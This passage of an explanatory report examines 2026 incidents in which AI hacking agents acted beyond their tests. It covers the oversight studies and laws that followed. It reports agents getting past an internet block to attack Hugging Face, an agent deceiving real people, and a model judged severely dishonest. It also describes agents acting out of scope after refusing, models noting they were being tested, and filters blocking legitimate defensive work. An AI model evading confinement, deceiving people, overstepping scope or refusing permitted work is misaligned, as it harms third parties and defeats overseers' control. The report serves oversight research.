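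In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, describes replays of the scenario in which telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A lack of understanding is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks. Explicitly forbidding the agent to contact the person might still work better than telling it that the person is real.

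Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

Anthropic's tone changed between its two responses. In August, it said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about safe testing. Its October assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

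### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's own tests also led to incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic says it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. The cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in such tests.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
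|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got past the block | Given on purpose | Open by mistake |
| What the agents knew | Recognised that the attack was outside their task | Uncertain at the time | Told that they were in a simulation |
| Known effect | Intruders in part of Hugging Face's systems | Real people deceived, malicious code refused | Unauthorised access to three organisations |

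On Anthropic's account, nothing confined Claude, so it did not escape, although news reports often say the agents at both companies did. If Claude believed the company it was attacking was simulated, as it had been told, its behaviour is easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents, because the attack was its assigned task. That makes the human error more serious, since one wrong setting was enough to turn an exercise into a real intrusion. Checking the connection before each run could have caught the error.

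Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that will initially run for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR's work at OpenAI was narrower. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR says that nothing important was removed without an explicit note.

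### California's lawsuit

American states began asking questions within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". The accusation is overstated, because OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The failure was mostly in how people responded to the first two. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September.

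On 16 November, California sued two OpenAI entities for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how safely it tested them, and put growth ahead of safety. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

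The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's report concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. METR's count of about 700 agents supports the state's claim that hundreds took part. But missing a warning is different from knowingly endangering the public, and neither report establishes what senior staff knew. The complaint also says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own alert came first, and it then contacted Hugging Face.

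California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mills describes at least 80 of these incidents as undisclosed, but Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI had made 27 public. On those figures, at least 54 were undisclosed.

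The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which could cover anything from one agent opening a forbidden web page to hundreds of agents attacking another company. The incidents could also be a very small share of OpenAI's test runs, since the July experiments alone used tens of thousands of agents. That would be little comfort to the organisations affected. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it details of the full set of incidents.

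In a reply quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. The quoted reply does not address the figure of 80. The cases at Anthropic and AISI support OpenAI's point that the problem is common, but each organisation could still have been negligent.

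California wants a court order against the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted each of 81 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $405,000. The state could argue for a much higher count, such as one violation for each person affected. Even so, an order that lets a court supervise how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to the company than the money.

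### Does European law reach a test?

In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

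The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act, which is potentially far more than California's basic penalties. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

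The main legal doubt is whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research, and some lawyers argue that a test before release is research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument may be easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than for the prototype that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never meant to release. If the exemption covers such tests, European regulators could inspect a model once customers are using it with its safeguards on, but might have no say while its developer tests it without them.

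## Limits on who may use the strongest cyber models

OpenAI and Anthropic switched off cyber safeguards to test their models, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. Since the spring of 2026, both companies have also chosen which customers may do security work with fewer restrictions. A provider is well placed to do this because it can refuse a request before anything reaches a target's network, but it has to judge from an application form whether a stranger intends to test systems or attack them.

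### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began by restricting access to the model itself, offering Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

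Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Pellworth Dairies would not have qualified, although the maker of its shop software might have.

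In the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members, or about one in a thousand of those who would need the tools if the total is 200,000.

In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Claude Mythos 5 to people who could not use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model. Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask the scanner for an exploit. A person must approve every patch before it can be applied.

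In October, Anthropic extended direct access to individuals who pass a check. Six months earlier, it had offered this class of model to only about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. All three include the newer Mythos 5.1, with limits on what users in each tier may ask it to do. Individuals with a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier. Glasswing members move to the highest, where Anthropic and the US government together review each new organisation in depth.

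Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Anthropic may refuse an organisation if the organisation's identity cannot be confirmed, if its main business is not cyber defence, or if a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

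Approval covers only the approved organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to test Pellworth's network with Claude needs a second approval for that service, and Pellworth may receive only finished work, such as a report. The published application requirements do not include signed rules of engagement for each test, so a vetted firm could still aim the model at a company that never agreed to one. Anthropic would have to detect this from the firm's requests.

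Ordinary users can ask Claude to review code, find flaws in their own programs and sort security alerts. The filters may interrupt them if they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic divided blocked requests into two groups. The first, which included writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, stayed blocked even for people who applied through the ordinary form. The second, which included exploiting vulnerabilities, has legitimate uses, so verified users could get permission.

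### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two main tiers. Individuals can apply for Blue, while Red is generally open only to organisations. OpenAI asks organisations about their cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key. They also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

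The terms on OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of its application page, put much of the risk on the customer. Customers must report suspected misuse immediately, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. If somebody misuses a customer's access and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limit on the customer's liability does not apply. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to this.

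Approved users still get the standard safeguards until they switch Daybreak on for a request. Most of a security team's requests to an AI model, such as summarising a meeting, need no special permission.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests for users in each tier. OpenAI wrote the requests, which included developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for an ordinary user and 2.0% for a Blue user, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%.

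Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filter around the model. The model itself has also learned to refuse, and it refused nearly all of these requests. OpenAI chose requests at the offensive end, so the test is weak evidence about everyday defensive work.

OpenAI is even stricter with GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful if misused. These customers must already have Red approval, pass a separate review and connect from internet addresses they have registered.

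| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary user | Anyone with an account | Reviewing and fixing one's own code |
| Anthropic, Defense | Verified individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer blocks |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Verified organisations | More than Defense |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations reviewed with the US government, and Glasswing members | The highest level of access |
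| OpenAI, ordinary user | Anyone with an account | Reviewing and fixing code |
| OpenAI, Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Red | Verified organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

Identity checks don't stop an honest user's agent from going astray, as happened at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI also urges Daybreak customers to use the automatic review that the July agents lacked.

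### What providers record and how they link accounts

Anthropic requires programme members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automatic filters flag. Some organisations are exempt from retention, which leaves Anthropic with much less to search if it later suspects misuse. OpenAI likewise does not waive retention merely because it has approved a customer. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that safeguards for its partners, such as consultancies that use the models for clients, "can include" logging and human oversight.

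Filters check requests as they arrive, but a single request often reveals little. Suppose ten accounts each ask about a different server at Pellworth. Any one of them could belong to a technician, but if they share payment details and are active at the same hours, they look more like one person surveying the whole company.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes using such metadata to find networks of accounts and trace them to an organisation, instead of banning accounts one at a time. In the largest case, which did not involve hacking, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of harvesting Claude's answers to train its own models, partly through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, which suggests that bans may not stop a well-funded opponent for long.

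When Anthropic finds misuse, it bans the accounts, adjusts its filters and, where appropriate, shares what it has learned with authorities and other companies. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that appear to resell access or operate from countries it does not serve. Some cases begin with outside tips, such as one from a research group that led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation.

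Detection sometimes came too late to prevent harm. One Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Attackers also use stolen access to paid models, so their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. One hacktivist ran a campaign this way for a month.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable or Mythos models, only on weaker ones. This could mean that the restrictions worked or that Anthropic missed some misuse. One case suggests the restrictions had at least some effect. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's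 model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

### Attackers who can run their own model

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that such safeguards cannot stop a determined attacker. They consider an attacker who wants money, has technical skill and mainly lacks labour. An AI agent supplies that labour, and it can fail often because a few successes among thousands of cheap attempts are enough to make a profit.

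They argue that each safeguard has a weakness. A model trained without exploits in its data can still reason about code well enough to work out new attacks. Training a model to refuse works only until someone who has the model retrains it. Filters check individual requests, so they can miss harm that comes from a series of innocent-looking steps. Limits on access fail once a model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run it, because its developer can no longer watch its use, update its safeguards or withdraw it.

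This point is hard to dispute for a model that is already public. An identity check by a company in California could not have affected an ARTEX user who ran a Chinese model at home.

One reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The forecast was roughly right, since by November the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's practice networks. That gave defenders about seven months from the start of Glasswing. How much the delay helped depends on how they used it, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

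Another reply is that restrictions make attacks more expensive. Suppose an attacker has $9,000, and a restricted model would cost $150 per attempt and succeed 30% of the time. The attacker could make 60 attempts and expect 18 break-ins. With an open model that costs the same but succeeds only 10% of the time, the attacker could expect 6, so the restriction would prevent two-thirds of the break-ins. But if the open model costs $50 per attempt, the attacker can make 180 attempts and again expect 18 break-ins. Restrictions therefore help most when open models are both weaker and no cheaper, but the popularity of cheap Chinese models among attackers using ARTEX suggests that open models are often cheaper.

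The lead of closed models matters most for skills that open models do not yet have. In February, Zhuo and colleagues thought agents might not routinely discover zero-days. Two months later, Mythos Preview was finding them routinely, and only Glasswing members could use it. Restricting a model may also slow copying, since nobody can harvest answers from a model they cannot reach. Anthropic says that seven Chinese labs harvested answers from its generally available models after February, but that it saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has an interest in how the public sees them.

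Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build strong hacking agents themselves, keep them on audited practice networks and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. This plan also depends on limiting access, because it assumes the hacking agents will stay where their developers put them. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment.

The objection therefore shows that provider safeguards cannot keep dangerous skills from attackers permanently, but it is much weaker against the claim that they can do so for several months, which is closer to what Anthropic promised.

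### The complaint from defenders

Restrictions also stop people who have done nothing wrong. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of Git, a tool programmers use to track changes. Claude Code blocked the request as a violation of the usage policy and referred Helton to the verification programme. By August, many defenders were reporting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

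Verification can also fail. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says OpenAI turned them down after they passed the identity check, though Anthropic had approved them instantly. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule or explain such decisions. OpenAI also removed some Blue users' access after a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

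These are individual complaints, and nobody has published how often the filters stop legitimate work. A false alarm probably disrupts a small company more than a large one. Microsoft can ask its contacts at Anthropic about a blocked request, while Pellworth's only technician must fill in a form and may wait seven business days for an answer, a delay that an attacker with an open model doesn't face.

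The providers largely accept the complaint. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work" and offers Daybreak as the remedy. In June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to make Mythos-level capabilities available to everyone. It has since added more access tiers, as well as products that return only finished results.

These remedies help more with older models than with the newest. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they get the same treatment as ordinary users on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also says the vetting checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

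### What the law asks of people who use agents

The providers' rules are private contracts. Public law on intrusions is mostly older than AI agents and concerns the person who breaks in.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Launching an agent fits this wording well. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the operator of exploit_agent could not avoid liability by saying that the system chose the victims. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

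These laws require intent, so they are hard to apply to accidents. If Pellworth's tester tells an agent to stay on the website and the agent breaks into a supplier, the tester did not intend that intrusion. The supplier might sue for negligence, but a prosecutor would have a difficult case. Neither law requires anyone to watch an agent while it runs.

The law of armed conflict protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is influential but not binding, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does.

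*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) applies this test to three civilian hackers. One uses a language model to help write an attack program and then launches it. Another has an agent propose each step and approves it. The last gives a group of agents a broad goal and lets them choose and carry out the attacks. The first two clearly take a direct part in hostilities, but it is not obvious that the third does, because the agents make the decisions that cause harm after the person has left. The guidance would tend to treat the third hacker like a civilian who builds weapons and keeps civilian protection.

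One objection is that planting a mine counts as direct participation, even if the mine explodes weeks after the person who laid it has gone. Saito and colleagues reply that the person who lays a mine has already built the decision into the device, while an agent makes new decisions. Their reply is more convincing when the agent's instructions are broad. An agent told to disrupt the enemy's supplies has to choose the victims itself, but telling it to disable one named military server is quite like laying a mine. Saito and colleagues therefore want to measure how much a person had decided at launch, which they say existing technical tools for AI governance do not record.

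If they are right, a hacker who supervises an agent's every step can lose protection from attack, while one who leaves the agent unsupervised may keep that protection. That would be perverse for anyone who wants people to supervise agents. Both hackers could still be prosecuted under national law.

### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act does not require a person to supervise each run.

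It does require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. An agent that only tests Pellworth's security would generally not count as one.

American officials have already restricted access without a new law. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that an export-control directive required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the two models. Anthropic disabled both, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. By August, it was offering Mythos 5 again.

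Members of Congress want more permanent rules. According to "The strongest AI bills yet", published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, three major proposals, none of which had become law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. This liability could help a company in Hugging Face's position, since it would not have to show that anyone intended the attack. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

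| Rule | Does a person have to oversee a hacking agent? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised-access offences | No | Afterwards, to assign blame |
| Law of armed conflict | No | During a conflict, to decide whom an enemy may attack, and afterwards |
| EU AI Act, powerful models | No, but the developer must manage risks | Before and after release |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but most hacking agents fall outside this group | During use |
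| MONITOR Act (proposed) | No, but officials would approve the model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not each run, but evaluators would work inside the company | During development, with liability afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | When the regulator evaluates or blocks a model |

Anthropic's requirement that a person approve each patch from its scanner is therefore stricter than anything these laws require for a hacking agent. But it applies to one product, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone's permission.

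## What meaningful human oversight would require

Hardly any laws require a person to monitor a hacking agent while it runs, so testers and their clients mostly decide for themselves what oversight should involve. The phrase "human in the loop" is little help to them because it also describes GTG-1002's operators and the OpenAI staff who let a flagged test continue.

Oversight that protects a system's owner needs a defined scope, information the overseer can understand, enough time to judge it, the authority and means to stop the agent, a reliable record, and a named person who answers for the outcome. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists four components of effective oversight for agents in general: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. A penetration test also needs a scope and a named person, because only the owner's permission makes it legal. Any of the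 six conditions can be documented but missing in practice, so the client should check them.

### Checking the six conditions

Suppose Pellworth hires a tester to run an agent on its network for a week. The rules of engagement limit the test to the website, the login page and the file server, and the tester includes that list in the agent's instructions.

Instructions alone are weak protection. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 security tasks that could be completed only by breaking the stated scope. Depending on the model, the agents stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Real tests usually offer some permitted way forward, so the researchers treat the rates of violation they found as an upper limit.

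Putting a person in charge of an AI agent does not ensure that testing stays in scope. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours, the same practice network and the same scope. Of the 20 testers with AI, 15 tested something out of scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. In one case, the agent suggested testing a forbidden network and the tester picked that option from a list. The agent identified the network as outside the original scope but carried on, treating the tester's choice as permission.

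The network should therefore enforce the scope. Pellworth can check this before the test by setting up a harmless decoy machine outside the scope and having the tester try to reach it from the agent's computer. If the connection succeeds, the scope holds only if the agent follows its instructions. Software should also enforce approval gates. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that it enforces some of them, while others exist only as instructions. A person can decide doubtful cases. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a program that estimates the probability that a newly found system is in scope and refers the decision to the tester when that probability is close to 50%.

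The client can also easily test whether the overseer can understand the information. Most people would learn very little from a request that shows only a line of code and an internet address. They would learn more if it stated that the agent would use the technician's password on the backup server, which is not on the list and may hold payroll data. The client can show ten past requests to a tester who has not followed the work, and ask what each would do and whether anyone could undo it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people found agents' activity records cumbersome to check, and a new display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

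The client can check whether reviewers have enough time by comparing the number of requests with the hours they worked. If the typical approval took four seconds, reviewers were approving most requests without evaluating them.

A surprise drill tests whether the people overseeing the agent have the authority and means to stop it. Pellworth's manager phones the tester's firm at night, asks for a halt, and measures the time until the agent's last connection ends. Whoever answers must be able to stop every copy of the agent without asking a superior.

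To check the record of the test, the client can pick 20 actions at random from Pellworth's own network logs and look for them in the tester's log, then do the same in reverse. The agent must not be able to edit either log, and its summary can't replace them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, one AI-assisted report named the wrong machine as the source of credentials, and another described a suspected flaw as an account takeover although nobody had taken over an account. Experts rejected 25.5% of the findings from testers with AI, but also about 19% of those from testers without it. The larger burden was volume, because experts had to judge 411 submissions from testers with AI and 139 from those without.

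The rules should also name the person on duty for each hour of the test, so that the client can ask them afterward which requests they refused and why. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that a user who delegates work to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions. The person on duty should not profit from approving requests. If a tester's firm earns a bonus for each finding, the tester has a reason to approve another step.

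### The arithmetic of approval

As an illustration, an agent that takes two actions a second takes 7,200 an hour. If 1% of those actions need approval and each approval takes two minutes, the agent creates 72 requests and 144 minutes of review an hour, enough work for 2.4 full-time reviewers.

reviewers needed = actions per hour × share needing approval × minutes per review ÷ 60

| Actions an hour | Share needing approval | Minutes per review | Requests an hour | Reviewers needed |
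|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 1% | 2 | 72 | 2.4 |
| 7,200 | 5% | 2 | 360 | 12 |
| 7,200 | 1% | 10 | 72 | 12 |
| 7,200 | 0.1% | 10 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 7,200 | 0.1% | 2 | 7.2 | 0.24 |
| 720 | 1% | 2 | 7.2 | 0.24 |

If Pellworth's tester is the only reviewer in the first case, each request gets 50 seconds instead of two minutes. If the tester runs three such agents, each request gets less than 17 seconds. The gate is then a formality, because the tester cannot work out what each approval permits in that time.

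Staffing the first case properly around the clock would take about seven eight-hour shifts a day. The university study of ARTEMIS assumed a rate of $60 an hour for a professional tester. At that rate, review would cost $144 an hour, more than twice the cost of running the better version of ARTEMIS.

These figures assume that the agent does other work while it waits. An agent that stops at each gate works for 50 seconds on average and then waits two minutes for approval, so it makes only about 21 requests an hour. One person can review those in 42 minutes, but the agent runs at 29% of its full speed. One person can carefully review an agent running at full speed only if few of its actions need approval.

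Reducing the share of actions that need approval from 1% to 0.1% cuts the review work to about 14 minutes an hour. But nobody will review the other 99.9% in advance, so a mistake about which actions need approval becomes much more serious.

### How often supervisors notice errors

People miss many problems even when they have enough time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

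The participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor safeguard. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Slower checking may find more defects, but the longer time also includes fixing them.

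A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible one, they caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In a penetration test, an agent may produce hundreds of correct results between two errors, so reviewers' attention has much longer to fade.

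Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. If the same holds for security work, a client should care more about whether the overseer knows how to break into networks than whether they are used to the tool.

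### How approval habits change

People tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Repeated requests for approval can make this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect in an experiment. According to Hyrax, a website that relays the results, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the illustrative case above, a lone reviewer would reach the fiftieth request in about 42 minutes.

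An automatic classifier did far better, catching 89% of the same commands. But if a test involved five dangerous actions and the classifier's errors were independent, it would miss at least one 44% of the time. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the result. The people in the experiment were approving a coding agent's commands, and professional penetration testers might be more suspicious.

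Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since a careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad.

Users' oversight habits also change over months. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki puts the increase at from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. That is sensible with a programmer's agent, whose edits the user can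 reverse, but it would be risky at Pellworth, where an interruption after the payroll file has left the network comes too late.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, overseers get less practice at it and lose track of the details, so they are least prepared to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the next agent may learn to write smooth summaries that get approved without scrutiny.

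This position paper takes much of its evidence on lost skills from other kinds of work, such as essay writing. But several of its remedies don't depend on the reviewer staying alert. A testing firm could plant a dummy request for a forbidden machine among the real ones, and relieve any reviewer who approves it. It could check whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same. It could rotate reviewers, make them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and have them regularly do tests without AI.

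Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to the measure. A reviewer who knows that the firm tracks review times can wait 30 seconds before clicking. Planted requests are harder to game, because the reviewer has to notice what is wrong with them.

One objection is that people will get used to agents as they got used to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while other steps are already running. The figures on experienced users suggest that people do adapt, but partly by approving fewer actions themselves.

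### Approving plans and approving steps

If reviewers tire of small requests, they could judge a whole plan before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways for people to supervise agents that operate websites, using 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people reviewed plans, but these people were not correspondingly better at correcting a problematic action once it was visible on the screen.

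Hyrax reports that, in Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only about 3% of individual approval prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

An approved plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, one agent explicitly refused to test networks outside its scope but took out-of-scope actions later in the same run. Planning therefore has to be combined with other kinds of supervision. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, watched the agent live and reviewed its work afterwards.

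Yu and colleagues also recorded what testers did while their agents ran. Of 1,131 interventions, 243 restricted or stopped the agent, and testers made about 200 of those without being asked. When the agent asked a question or reported back, only 6.7% of the replies restricted it. Agents may have asked mostly about harmless steps, but if testers had only answered requests, most of the restrictions in this experiment would not have happened. Pellworth's tester therefore needs time to watch the agent as well as answer it.

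### The case for expert supervision

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, tested AI agents on moving through a practice company network. In each run, the agent followed an expert's plan, wrote its own plan, or worked from the goal alone. In the simpler of two scenarios, three of five models completed all nine steps of the expert's plan. Working from the goal alone, the best model completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself, and the next best completed 4 of 11.

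These scores are hard to compare because the agents working alone chose their own tasks and the researchers reported the best of several runs. The advantage was much smaller in the harder scenario, where the best agents completed 6 of 10 tasks with the expert's plan and 10 of 20 without it.

Mamun and colleagues also looked for signs of lost control. Some agents repeated a failing step with trivial changes, in one case for 29 minutes. Others continued as if they had obtained an administrator's password when they had not. The study concludes that such operations need "rigorous expert oversight". But it tested expert planning, and the problems it found were mostly failures of reliability, which are becoming less common. The models dated from late 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved AISI's hardest range in all 12 attempts without an expert.

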